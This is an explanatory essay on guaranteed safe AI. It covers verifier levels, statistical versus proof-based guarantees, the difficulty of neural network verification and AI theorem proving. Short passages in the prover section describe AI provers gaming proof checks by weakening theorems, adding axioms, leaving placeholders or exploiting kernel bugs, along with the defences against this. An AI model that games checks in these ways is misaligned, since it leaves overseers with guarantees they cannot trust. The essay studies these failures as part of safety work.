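# Can statistical certificates replace proofs in guaranteed safe AI?

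## What guaranteed safe AI proposals promise

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for building AI systems with a quantitative safety guarantee, of the kind society already expects for aircraft, medical devices and nuclear power plants. The name comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), a position paper whose seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. It argues that testing can find faults but cannot show that none remain. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day. The paper proposes checking an AI system against an explicit mathematical model of its surroundings and letting the system act only as far as the check allows.

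Proponents of guaranteed safe AI disagree about what kind of guarantee it should provide. Some accept only mathematical proof. Others also accept statistical bounds, or estimates that become correct only as computing time grows without limit. These would give a regulator very different levels of assurance, but the founding documents do not always distinguish between them.

### The three components

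Suppose a driverless cart must stay within ten metres of a yard's centre line as it crosses the yard. This case is easy, because engineers of robots and drones routinely write such requirements, but it has all the parts of a guaranteed safe AI proposal.

A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. Let x be the cart's distance from the centre line in metres, negative on the left. Each second the controller steers the cart halfway back to the line, and the wind then pushes it sideways by some amount w, so its next position is x/2 + w. A *safety specification* defines mathematically which outcomes are acceptable. Here it could require that x stays between −10 and 10, or, more leniently, that the cart has at most a 0.1% chance of leaving that region during a trip. A *verifier* is the procedure that establishes to what extent the controller meets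 the specification in the world model.

If the model rules out gusts that push the cart more than five metres, verification takes one line. A cart inside the region is at most ten metres out. Steering reduces that to at most five, and the worst gust adds five, so the cart is still inside a second later, and the same argument applies to every second after that. If a neural network does the steering, this argument is no longer enough, because someone first has to establish what the network does at every position.

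Definition 3.1 of the position paper generalises from cases like this. In plain words, an AI system is guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative guarantee that a verifier has derived from a world model and a safety specification, on three conditions. The specification has to express how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier has to deliver a proof certificate, a probabilistic bound, an asymptotic guarantee or something comparable. And the world model has to cover every future effect that bears on the specification, if feasible by *overapproximation*, which means that it allows everything the real system might do and possibly more. (A certificate is a record that lets another party check a guarantee more cheaply than its producer found it. An asymptotic guarantee holds in the limit, as data or computation grows without end.)

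The appendix formalizes this with four mathematical objects. The policy π is the AI system seen as a rule from past observations to actions, and m is a world model. A specification ψ assigns each pair of policy and model a number between 0 and 1, and a verifier V "computes or estimates" that number. The system qualifies if V's output falls in a permissible set. The words "or estimates" are important here. The policy can be built in any way, and can even be a network that nobody understands, provided the verifier can establish what the definition requires.

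World models have to represent two kinds of uncertainty. Probabilistic (or Bayesian) uncertainty can be quantified, as when weather records show how often a gust of a given strength blows across the yard. Under Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, there are no grounds for any particular probability, as when a worker may or may not leave a forklift in the cart's path. Computer scientists call a model that leaves such a choice open *nondeterministic*, which does not mean random. The model lists the possibilities, and the verifier has to show that the specification holds for each one. The formal world model therefore returns a set of probability distributions for every state and action, rather than a single distribution. If the cart leaves the region with probability 0.01% when the path is clear and 3% when the forklift is there, the verifier must report 3%, however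 rarely anyone parks there.

### Where testing ends and guarantee begins

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Level | What the verifier does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Tries the system out ad hoc |
| 2 | Runs a standard set of tests, so that auditors can compare systems |
| 3 | Fills in test templates at random, for wider coverage |
| 4 | Invents new inputs in response to the system's outputs, to trip it up (black-box fuzzing) |
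| 5 | Does the same with a view of the system's internal states (white-box fuzzing) |
| 6 | Runs a probabilistic search that would cover every possible input if it ran forever |
| 7 | Adds white-box fuzzing to that search, so that it visits the likeliest trouble spots early |
| 8 | Adds a formula for how much remains uncovered after a finite run |
| 9 | Establishes a number that the true probability of failure cannot exceed (in the best case, zero) |
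| 10 | Does the same with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

The proposal requires a verifier at level 8, 9 or 10 for strong guarantees. Up to level 5, the scale describes increasingly sophisticated testing. Level 6 adds a theorem, but it applies to an infinite run, which no developer can carry out. Only from level 8 can a developer stop the run after a finite time and know how much it has missed. The step from level 9 to 10 matters less than it seems to. For a formal proof, according to a footnote, people need to understand only the program that checks it, which can be written in a few hundred lines of code.

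Yet Definition 3.1 allows asymptotic guarantees, which are what levels 6 and 7 provide. A system can therefore count as guaranteed safe even if its verifier falls below the paper's threshold for strong guarantees. This is consistent, because the definition covers all guaranteed safe systems and the threshold only picks out the stronger ones. But someone who reads "guaranteed safe" on a product could not tell whether its verifier meets that threshold.

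### Four claims that sound alike

Nora Ammann, one of the seventeen, later sorted the possible guarantees into three kinds by what they establish: yes/no proofs, sound bounds and proofs of convergence (*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, 2025). Statistical guarantees from samples are a fourth kind, and the cart can illustrate all four.

A yes/no proof establishes that something never happens in the model. The result has no remaining probability of failure and no confidence level. The one-line argument about the cart is a proof of this kind if the model excludes gusts above five metres. Ammann gives the example of a proof that two subsystems never operate at the same time.

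Now suppose stronger gusts can occur, with a probability of at most one in a million in any given second. The cart can leave the region only in a second with such a gust, so over a trip of 1,000 seconds the probability of leaving is at most 1,000 × 1/1,000,000, or 0.1%. This is a *sound bound*, meaning that it is provably never below the true probability of failure in the model. The true probability is probably lower, since a six-metre gust does no harm to a cart on the centre line, but the argument doesn't require knowing how much lower.

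Soundness in this sense means that everything one derives is true. Completeness means that one can derive everything that is true, and a safety argument can do without it. In Ammann's illustration, a model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees is accurate without being exact. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since "at most 100%" is a sound bound on any machine's failure probability. Researchers call such bounds vacuous. It is hard to find a bound that is both sound and low.

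A PAC guarantee ("probably approximately correct", a term from learning theory) is based on random samples. Suppose a simulator draws gusts from the weather records and sends the cart on 3,000 independent trips, and the cart stays inside on all of them. If its true chance of leaving were 0.1% per trip or more, the probability of it staying inside on all 3,000 trips would be at most 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, just under 5%. The developer can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the chance is below 0.1%. In general, with confidence 1 − β over the samples drawn, the claim fails on at most a fraction ε of new cases from the same distribution. In this example, β is 5% and ε is 0.1%.

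The sound bound and the PAC guarantee both give 0.1%, but they mean different things. The PAC guarantee's confidence is a property of the method, so of all the developers who run this test on a cart that is too dangerous, up to one in twenty will see a clean record and certify it. The guarantee also covers only the wind distribution that the simulator sampled from. Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar example, in which an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without intervention probably has a failure rate below one per million miles on similar roads. "Probably" here means only 63% confidence, because a vehicle that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without failing. Reaching 95% confidence would take about three million miles without a failure.

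PAC guarantees have no level on the scale. They come with a formula for a finite run, as level 8 requires, but an unlucky sample can make them false, so they do not reach level 9. An ordinary batch of tests, which is level 2 or 3 by technique, also supports a PAC guarantee if the tests are independent draws from a stated distribution. Sampling with a confidence level does not fit well with either the lower levels, which classify verifiers by how they search, or the upper levels, which classify them by what they establish.

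The weakest of the four is an estimate that converges to the right answer with more computation. Suppose the wind in the yard is nearly always mild, but a few times a year a storm funnels between two buildings. A program explores possible wind histories by making small changes to the last one it tried. Given unlimited time, it provably visits mild days and storms in the right proportions. But it may spend its first week exploring only mild days and report a failure probability of 0.1%, then reach the storms and raise the figure to 2%. This jump is consistent with the convergence theorem. Ammann concedes that one cannot trust a given estimate of this kind, because the search may have missed whole regions of the possibilities ("missing modes"). She adds that trustworthiness at least rises steadily with computation. Convergence alone doesn't guarantee this, since the program's output during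 the first week doesn't show whether the storms are still missing.

The formal definition is oddly strict about this case. It allows a verifier that never finishes and returns a set of candidate values at each moment, with successive sets nested. As printed, the sets grow over time, which looks like a mistake, because they would need to shrink for the answers to become more accurate. If they do shrink onto the true value, every set contains that value, so every interim answer is sound. The program that missed the storms does not behave this way, so on this reading the appendix excludes estimators that the main text allows.

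### How ARIA widened its aim

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, provided much of the money behind these ideas through a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. David Dalrymple, the position paper's lead author, was the programme's first director. The programme aimed to build a "gatekeeper", a set of AI tools that would model an application such as an electricity grid and let another AI system operate there only within verified limits.

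The machine-learning part of the programme's first thesis, published in February 2024, aimed at sound bounds. A few months later, version 1.1 of *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) broadened that aim "beyond sound bounds". The programme would now also fund estimates with only asymptotic guarantees of correctness, provided they incorporate adversarial training. Dalrymple placed the new range at levels 7 to 9 of the position paper's scale, on which level 7 is below the line for strong guarantees.

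Dalrymple's stated reason for the wider range is that it was necessary to capture all the approaches the programme wanted to explore. The body of the thesis gives a better reason, which is that proofs may be out of reach. He would like powerful but untrusted AI systems to search for proofs that a simple checker could then confirm, but he writes that it is uncertain whether this is feasible. Exact reasoning about a complex world model may be intractable. So the programme would in parallel explore another kind of "certificate", the recorded steps of a randomised algorithm that is provably asymptotically correct or probably approximately correct. An auditor checks that the steps are valid and that the random numbers came from a public source, but the algorithm's answer may still be wrong.

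The adversarial condition concerns the forklift. The verifier can sample the wind, which has probabilities, but it can't sample a choice that has none, so at level 7 it searches for the worst way the open choices could turn out. This is better than ignoring them, but if the search misses the worst case, the verifier reports a lower failure probability than the true maximum. For a safety guarantee, any error in that figure needs to be an overestimate.

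Later documents kept the wider aim. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), the call for a team to do the machine-learning work, presents proof certificates and asymptotic estimates as two ways to reject any plan whose estimated probability of violating the specification exceeds a threshold. ARIA withdrew the £18 million for that team later that year, but the specifications in the 2026 thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, still include upper bounds on the probability of harm.

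### Proof in the strict sense

A year earlier, two of the seventeen authors had proposed a stricter standard. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want powerful AI to consist of proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a formal proof that it meets its specification. Secure hardware would run the code only after checking its proof. Proofs can be very hard to find, but they are easy to check. One checker for the formal language Metamath is about 300 lines of Python. An untrusted AI can therefore find the proofs, and people need to trust only the checker.

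Their case against anything weaker than proof assumes an adversary. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that holds in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Because computers have finitely many states, they argue, a safety property that has no proof can be violated in some way, and a sufficiently capable AI may find it. They also reject strong evidence as a substitute, since an adversary can manufacture it, and write that "the only absolutely trustable information comes from mathematical proof."

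The theorem doesn't fully support the argument, because it guarantees that a proof exists but not that the proof is short enough for anyone to find or write down. A system may therefore be safe even if nobody has found a proof. The point about adversaries still holds, and it counts against PAC guarantees in particular. Those guarantees assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the samples, but an adversary who picks the cases can depart from that distribution.

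A strict proof can still allow some risk, however. Tegmark and Omohundro list, among their paper's open problems, finding methods to prove that undesirable outcomes have probabilities below specified limits. The cart's 0.1% bound is a theorem of this kind.

### The dispute over zero failure

Andrew Dickson, a critic of these proposals, conflated the two ideas. In a passage that Ammann quotes, he grants that rough estimates of failure rates would be a reasonable goal, but says that advocates mostly have in mind "strong proofs that can effectively guarantee failure rates of 0%" for complex software in the physical world.

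In a comment on the essay, Martinez Suñe replied that the position paper says otherwise. The specification may contain probabilities of harm, so the aim is a quantifiable bound on failure. A verifier can qualify without a formal proof if it computes such a bound with a known rate of convergence. Ammann calls the choice between total certainty and mere estimates a false dichotomy, and denies that guaranteed safe AI promises "100% safety".

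The defenders are right about the text of Definition 3.1, but Dickson's reading has some basis. The position paper's abstract describes a verifier that "provides an auditable proof certificate" and mentions none of the weaker options. Tegmark and Omohundro write of AI that never lies or escapes, and of contracts that hardware makes physically impossible to break. In a comment under Ammann's reply, Omohundro maintains that a complex system without a formal proof of its safety properties is very likely unsafe.

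The two replies also differ on what counts as a guarantee. Martinez Suñe asks for a known rate of convergence, which amounts to level 8. Ammann also includes convergence without a known rate, at levels 6 and 7, so a developer who had only the program that missed the storms would have a guarantee by Ammann's definition but not by Martinez Suñe's.

Allowing probabilities also weakens the guarantee. Dickson remarks that a 1% upper bound on the chance that a DNA synthesiser produces a dangerous pathogen is much less interesting than an assurance that it never will. For hazards of that size, a bound has to be very low to be useful, and Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the position paper took shape, does not believe that anyone can produce one. In a comment beneath Ammann's reply, he calls it "risible" to claim that non-vacuous sound overapproximations are feasible, and asks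 for a demonstration project instead of further argument.

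## Why exhaustive verification becomes infeasible

The proof about the cart took one line because a single number, its distance from the centre line, described its state. Describing a drone's state takes about twelve: three each for position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation. Laying a grid over the states to check them all, the obvious method, becomes infeasible well before twelve variables.

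### Covering a space with points

Suppose a verifier must show that a function h is never negative, where h might measure how far a system is from becoming unsafe. A computer can evaluate h only at finitely many points, so the verifier also needs a way to bound h between them. A *Lipschitz constant* provides this by capping how fast h can change. Let every variable run from 0 to 1, and let the constant be 10, so that changing each variable by at most d changes h by at most 10d. If h is at least 0.1 at some point (a margin of 0.1), it cannot be negative anywhere within 0.01 of that point in each variable. One such evaluation therefore verifies a cube 0.02 wide, and 50 of these cubes fit along each axis.

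With two variables this takes 50², or 2,500, evaluations. With six it takes 1.6 × 10¹⁰, which a computer that performs a billion evaluations per second finishes in 16 seconds. With twelve it takes 2.4 × 10²⁰, and the same computer would take about 7,700 years. This exponential growth with the number of variables is called the *curse of dimensionality*. Halving the margin doubles the number of points per axis, which in twelve dimensions multiplies the number of evaluations by 4,096.

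A cleverer arrangement of the points doesn't reduce the number needed. With n variables, each point verifies a volume of 0.02ⁿ, and the whole region has volume 1, so covering it takes at least 50ⁿ points. If the verifier leaves a gap, some function with the same Lipschitz constant and the same values at all the tested points is negative inside the gap. A verifier that uses only the constant and the tested values therefore needs at least that many points. Using fewer requires either more information about the system or giving up the claim about every state, as random sampling does.

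### State explosion and reachability

Models with finitely many states grow in the same way. If the yard has ten carts and we describe each very coarsely, with 20 possible positions, it has 20¹⁰, or about 10¹³, joint states. An eleventh cart multiplies that by 20. Computer scientists call this *state explosion*, and it is the standard obstacle for model checkers, programs that explore every state a system can reach. Model checkers can often handle huge numbers of states by describing whole sets of them with one formula, but only if the formulas stay short.

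Turning a continuous system into a finite one doesn't avoid the problem. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025) note in *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis* that discretising the state space frequently runs into the curse of dimensionality, and they look for a certificate function instead.

The same exponential growth occurs in Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method for finding every state from which a system can no longer avoid failure. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (Lin and Bansal, 2022) illustrates the method with a car that must avoid a circular obstacle. Each state x gets a score l(x), the car's distance from the obstacle, which is negative inside it. The value V(x, t) is the lowest score the car reaches between time t and the end of the run if it starts in state x at time t and steers as well as it can. If V(x, 0) is zero or less, even perfect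 steering ends in a collision. At the final time V equals l, and a solver works backwards from there, updating V at every point of a grid. The method covers nonlinear systems and worst-case disturbances, and it also yields the best steering command in every state.

The car has three state variables (two for position and one for heading), so a grid with 100 points per axis holds a million values. With five variables, it holds 10¹⁰ values, which take up about 80 gigabytes at eight bytes each. With six, it takes up eight terabytes, and the solver has to update every value at every time step. Lin and Bansal describe grid methods as practically intractable beyond about five dimensions. The tool DeepReach replaces the grid with a neural network, which avoids the memory problem but loses the guarantee.

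### The network as a second source of cost

Using a neural network to steer the cart or fly the drone makes verification harder. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) identifies the number of state variables and the size of the network as two bottlenecks in checking learned barrier functions.

Many networks in this field alternate weighted sums with ReLUs, units that are either on, passing a positive number through, or off, replacing a negative number with zero. Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network is a linear function, which is easy to check. But a network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, although many can never occur.

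The basic verification problem is to determine whether any input in a given region leads to a forbidden output. For ReLU networks this is NP-complete, so a fast general method would also solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast method. The usual way to show this is to translate logic puzzles into networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test problems that Edoardo Manino built this way. The puzzle, called 3-SAT, is to determine whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "a or b or not c". If true is 1 and false is 0, one ReLU can compute max(0, c − a − b), which is 0 if this clause is true and 1 if it is false. The sum of these outputs is the number of violated clauses. Two more ReLUs per variable can detect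 values strictly between 0 and 1, which the specification then excludes. The network has a forbidden output exactly if the puzzle has a solution, so proving the network safe means proving that the puzzle has no solution.

A single bad input proves that a network is unsafe, and anyone can check it by running the network. No comparably short proof is known for safety in general. Unless NP equals coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt, some safe networks have no short proof of safety.

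Quantitative guarantees are even harder to verify. To check a specification that caps the probability of harm, a verifier must measure how much of the input region is unsafe, not just whether any of it is. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues point out in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2024) that counting violations exactly is #P-hard, which makes it at least as hard as NP-complete problems. Unless P equals NP, no fast deterministic method can guarantee even a constant-factor approximation.

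### Bound propagation and branch-and-bound

Verifiers still solve many instances, mostly by computing bounds and splitting the problem where the bounds are too loose. In the cart example, suppose a network with two ReLUs computes the steering correction u = ½ReLU(x) − ½ReLU(−x), which always equals x/2. Before the wind acts, the next position is x − u.

The simplest method tracks an interval for each quantity. If x lies between −10 and 10, each ReLU gives something between 0 and 10, so u lies between −5 and 5, and x − u between −15 and 15. A five-metre gust raises the bound on the cart's distance to 20 metres, so the check fails even though the cart is safe. This happens because separate intervals don't record that u is large precisely when x is large.

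Linear bound propagation keeps track of this. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines, so every later quantity has upper and lower bounds that are linear in the input. With the best choice of lines, u is at least 0.75x − 2.5, so the next position before the wind is at most 0.25x + 2.5, which never exceeds 5. The same holds on the other side, and the gust adds five, so the cart provably stays inside.

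In larger networks, the linear bounds are usually too loose to prove safety. Branch-and-bound then splits the problem into two cases, either by fixing one ReLU as "on" or "off", which makes it exactly linear in each case, or by dividing the input region in two. It drops a case once the bounds prove it safe, splits the rest again, and stops early if it finds a real violation. With k undecided ReLUs, this can take 2ᵏ cases, so how far it gets in practice depends on how many cases the bounds eliminate early.

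### What verifiers handled in 2026

The annual VNN-COMP competition indicates the current scale of neural network verification. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that eight teams competed on 25 benchmarks in 2025. The 2026 edition had 13 programs and 30 benchmarks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch-and-bound. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182.

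| Benchmark | What the verifier checks | Parameters | Input variables | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Collision-avoidance advice to aircraft, over ranges of flight states | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| cersyve | Learned safety certificates, over the whole bounded state space | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 of 12 |
| ViT | Small vision transformers, near one image | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
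| TinyImageNet | An image classifier, near one image | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| VGGNet16 | A large image classifier, near one image | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

Verification of ACAS Xu has become much faster. It originally took between seconds and days per property, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three programs solved every instance within a limit of about two minutes, and α,β-CROWN often took about two seconds.

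The result in the last row, for the 138-million-parameter network VGGNet16, shows only that limited changes to the pixels of one image don't alter its classification. It doesn't extend to other images. A safety guarantee needs a property that holds in every state. The cersyve benchmark tests for such properties, but its networks have a few thousand parameters and its systems have at most six variables. So far, verifiers have handled large networks or whole state spaces, but not both at once. Today's largest language models are more than a thousand times bigger than VGGNet16, and nobody has a formal specification of what they should do near a given input, let alone for all inputs.

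A verifier that reports "safe" in the competition also doesn't have to supply a proof that others can check, so it matters how far one can trust these programs. Ladner and colleagues mention requiring such a proof as a longer-term goal. Even α,β-CROWN drew one penalty for an answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. A program called ACT reported all 200 instances of the ViT benchmark as proved, compared with 123 for the overall winner. But ACT drew ten penalties elsewhere, and the ViT benchmark is a poor test for false "safe" reports because its designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, drew no penalties, although its developers built it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code.

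One entrant, SobolBox, didn't attempt proofs. It samples inputs, searches for the extremes of the output, and reports "safe" if the extremes it finds are acceptable, which its developer calls a "high-confidence but unsound" answer. It matched the best verifiers on two benchmarks with two and four input variables, but received two penalties on image-generating networks with five input variables. The competition scores SobolBox's "safe" answers like any other entrant's unless another program produces a counterexample.

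### Compact proofs

Verifiers like these don't require an understanding of the network. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) investigated whether proofs can be made shorter with mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the algorithm that a trained network has learned. The researchers trained 151 copies of a tiny transformer, with one layer and one attention head, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average the copies were right 99.92% of the time. Inspection showed that they give about 3.4 times as much attention to each number as to the next smaller one, and then copy whatever they attend to.

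The team then wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies that each give a guaranteed lower bound on accuracy. They used the computation needed to run each proof as an approximation of its length.

| Strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on all 16.8 million inputs | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Use the division of the model into separate paths | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of what the paths do | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

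The second strategy takes about four million times less computation than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The third takes another 16 times less, but it guarantees only that the error rate is below about 30%, for models that err on fewer than one in a thousand inputs. With a cruder treatment of the unexplained remainder, one of the short proofs guarantees an accuracy of only 0.0003%.

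The main obstacle is that remainder, the part of the model's behavior that the explanation doesn't cover and that looks like noise. The noise is small in practice, but a proof has to cover the worst way it could combine, and that worst case grows from one component to the next. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), a successor that outlines how to build such proofs for larger models, bounds each layer's error by multiplying the previous layer's error by a Lipschitz constant. The bound can therefore also grow exponentially with depth. If that constant were 2, thirty layers could amplify an early error a billionfold.

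A more detailed explanation of how a network works can tighten the bound without lengthening the proof. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* reports that Wu and colleagues showed this in 2025 for small networks that compute group operations (a generalisation of addition on a clock face). But the method's main use so far may be to grade explanations rather than to certify systems, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents it that way.

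Work on larger transformers has given up some rigour. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) checks whether GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, keeps its next-word prediction under small perturbations of its internal representation. Its bounds include a safety multiplier chosen by experiment. Raising the multiplier from 1.5 to 2.0 eliminated false certificates across 450 checks on GPT-2 and a smaller model, but lowered the pass rate at one perturbation size from 54% to 40%. Since the evidence for the multiplier comes from those 450 checks, the result is closer to a statistical certificate than to a sound bound.

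### Structure that avoids the exponential

The grid argument applies when the verifier has almost no information about the system. Engineers usually have more, and four kinds of structure are especially useful.

*Decomposition* works if the system splits into parts that don't influence each other and the specification splits along the same lines. Splitting twelve variables into two independent groups of six reduces the grid from 2.4 × 10²⁰ points to 2 × 1.6 × 10¹⁰, and four independent groups of three need only 500,000. But if the parts affect each other even slightly, the verifier has to bound that influence before it can treat them separately.

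*Symmetry* helps if components are interchangeable. Twenty carts that can each be parked, loading, moving or charging have 4²⁰ joint states, about a trillion. If the carts are identical and the specification doesn't depend on which cart does what, the verifier only has to track how many are in each mode, which leaves 1,771 possibilities. If one cart has a faulty brake, it has to be tracked separately.

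*Monotonicity* means that a larger state, or a larger disturbance, always leads to a larger next state. The cart's rule x/2 + w has this property, so it is enough to check the cart at +10 with the strongest gust to the right and at −10 with the strongest gust to the left. For monotone systems with many variables, the two extreme corners of a box likewise bound everything that starts inside it. Trained networks may or may not be monotone. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN solved all 194 instances of a benchmark on networks for databases and video streaming, some of which require monotonicity. It found violations in all 50 instances of a monotonicity benchmark for the ACAS Xu networks. Lin and Bansal list monotone, linear, polynomial and convex dynamics among the special cases for which researchers have found alternatives to the general grid method.

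*Assume–guarantee reasoning* deals with parts that do interact. Suppose we can prove that each of two carts will stay in its lane for the next second if the other is in its lane now. Then if both start in their lanes, they stay there forever, and nobody has to examine their joint states. This reasoning also works with probabilistic guarantees. If each of ten components has at most a 0.01% chance of violating its guarantee while the others meet theirs, the chance that any guarantee fails is at most 0.1%, even if the failures are correlated. But the guarantees are hard to write. They must be strong enough to support the proofs about neighbouring components, weak enough to be true, and limited to a few variables. It is unclear what a camera system that detects pedestrians would guarantee, since nobody has a mathematical definition of a pedestrian.

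### Hard in the worst case

NP-completeness is a worst-case result about ReLU networks in general, so it doesn't show that a particular well-designed system is hard to verify. Manino's puzzle networks come directly from the hardness argument, and the larger ones have up to 100 variables and so up to 2¹⁰⁰ assignments. Four programs in the 2026 competition solved all 100 of them within a total time limit of 2.8 hours, so random puzzles of that size are evidently not the worst case.

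The difficulty of verification also depends on how the network is represented. ReluSplitter, another program described by Ladner and colleagues, converts a network into one that computes the same function but on which the same property is harder to verify. It does this by making ReLUs that would have stayed on or off throughout the region switch within it. Designers can make verification easier by choosing architectures with fast specialised verifiers or by training networks so that simple bounds on them are tight.

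Such training reduces accuracy, and it doesn't always make verification fast. Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with a state-of-the-art method of this kind and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. One classified 85% of the images correctly, but the verifier could certify only 60% as both correct and robust to tiny changes, and it ran out of time on 14%. Training for robustness to changes four times as large reduced ordinary accuracy to about 57% and timeouts to just over 1%. A developer can therefore often make verification easier by accepting lower performance, and whether that trade is acceptable depends on the application rather than on complexity theory.

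## What AI theorem provers change

The verifiers in the previous section work through cases by fixed rules. Mathematicians usually look for an idea that covers all the cases at once, like the one-line argument about the cart. Until recently, only people could find such ideas for difficult problems, but by late 2026 AI systems could too, often within hours and at low cost. Developers who settled for a statistical bound because a proof would have taken experts years now have less reason to do so. But no prover can write out an astronomically long proof, and a correct proof of the wrong statement is no use to a regulator.

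### Untrusted search, trusted checking

A *proof assistant* is software for writing proofs that a computer can check. In Lean and Rocq, two widely used ones, every proof breaks down into small steps that follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a small program called the *kernel* checks each step. As with the short Metamath checker, people have to trust the kernel and understand the statement being proved, but they don't have to read the proof.

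Suppose the cart has momentum, so its state includes its speed, and we want to prove that it never leaves the safe region. The hard part is finding an *invariant*, a set of states that contains all the starting states and no unsafe ones, and that the cart cannot leave within one second. There are infinitely many candidates, but checking one takes only a calculation about a single second of driving. If it passes, the cart stays in the safe region for all time. An AI can propose candidates. If one is wrong, the kernel rejects the proof, and only computing time is lost.

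An AI can also cheat by weakening the theorem, adding an axiom that makes the theorem trivial, or leaving a gap marked "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes EasyProver, a system that rules out all three. It fixes the theorem's statement before the search begins, and its final check rejects placeholders and any axiom that isn't on a short list. The AI can try anything within these limits. EasyProver uses an off-the-shelf Anthropic model whose agents delegate parts of a proof to further agents, more than 300 of them for the hardest proofs.

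The kernel could be a weak point because an AI searching for proofs might instead find a bug that makes the kernel accept a false one. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, says that AI agents are very effective at finding such bugs. Lean's developers published two post-mortems on these bugs in August 2026. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, so users can check a proof with all of them. Claude wrote one of the four and proved that it cannot accept a contradiction unless set theory itself contains one. The compiler that turns this kernel into a running program could still have bugs, so there is also a version in another programming language, Rust.

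Proofs of ordinary size are quick to check. The kernel that Claude wrote checks Lean's main mathematical library, 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds. But AI systems write much longer proofs than people do. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and the proof of another theorem has more than 50 million. De Moura writes that the current way of running independent kernels does not scale to proofs of this size.

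### Machine-checked mathematics

In August 2025 a leading prover solved just over half of PutnamBench, a collection of university competition problems written in formal languages. In October 2026 EasyProver solved 669 of 672. *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) reported a common view among researchers that AI would prove theorems at the level of a human PhD in about two years, and that forecast was about right for mathematics.

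AI provers have also moved from competition problems to research. In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions, with Lean versions, to ten problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reports that each solution cost less than $2,000, and points out that OpenAI didn't reveal how many problems it had spent that much on without success. The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* gives $2,000 as the total for all ten. Either figure is far less than the salary of a mathematician who spends a year on one such problem.

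Two months later OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, about 45% of them with Lean code. A blog post by a Lean expert, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), explains what a reader can conclude from that. OpenAI has since retracted three of the manuscripts because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. But of 290 theorems with Lean code, around 38 had code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a regulator who accepted "comes with machine-checked proof" as a criterion would have passed these papers even though their main claims had no formal proof.

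A formal statement can look right and still be wrong. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ if n is at least 3. Lean accepts it as well-formed, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert spots this at once, but errors are much harder to spot in the statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom formalised in 2026. The definitions it depends on take up about 5,600 lines, and Xena's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

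### AI-written verified software

For safety guarantees, proofs about programs matter more than proofs about groups. In his November 2025 talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark uses the word *vericoding* for a process in which a person writes a formal specification and an AI writes both the program and a proof that the program meets it. The success rates in his talk come from *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), which tested nine language models on thousands of specifications in three languages. Tegmark's figures count a task as solved if any of the nine models solved it, so each model on its own did worse.

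| Task | Solved by at least one model | Solved by the best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Program and proof in Dafny | 82% | 68% |
| Program and proof in Rust (with Verus) | 44% | 31% |
| Program and proof in Lean | 27% | 18% |
| Proof only, for existing Dafny programs | 96% | 89% |

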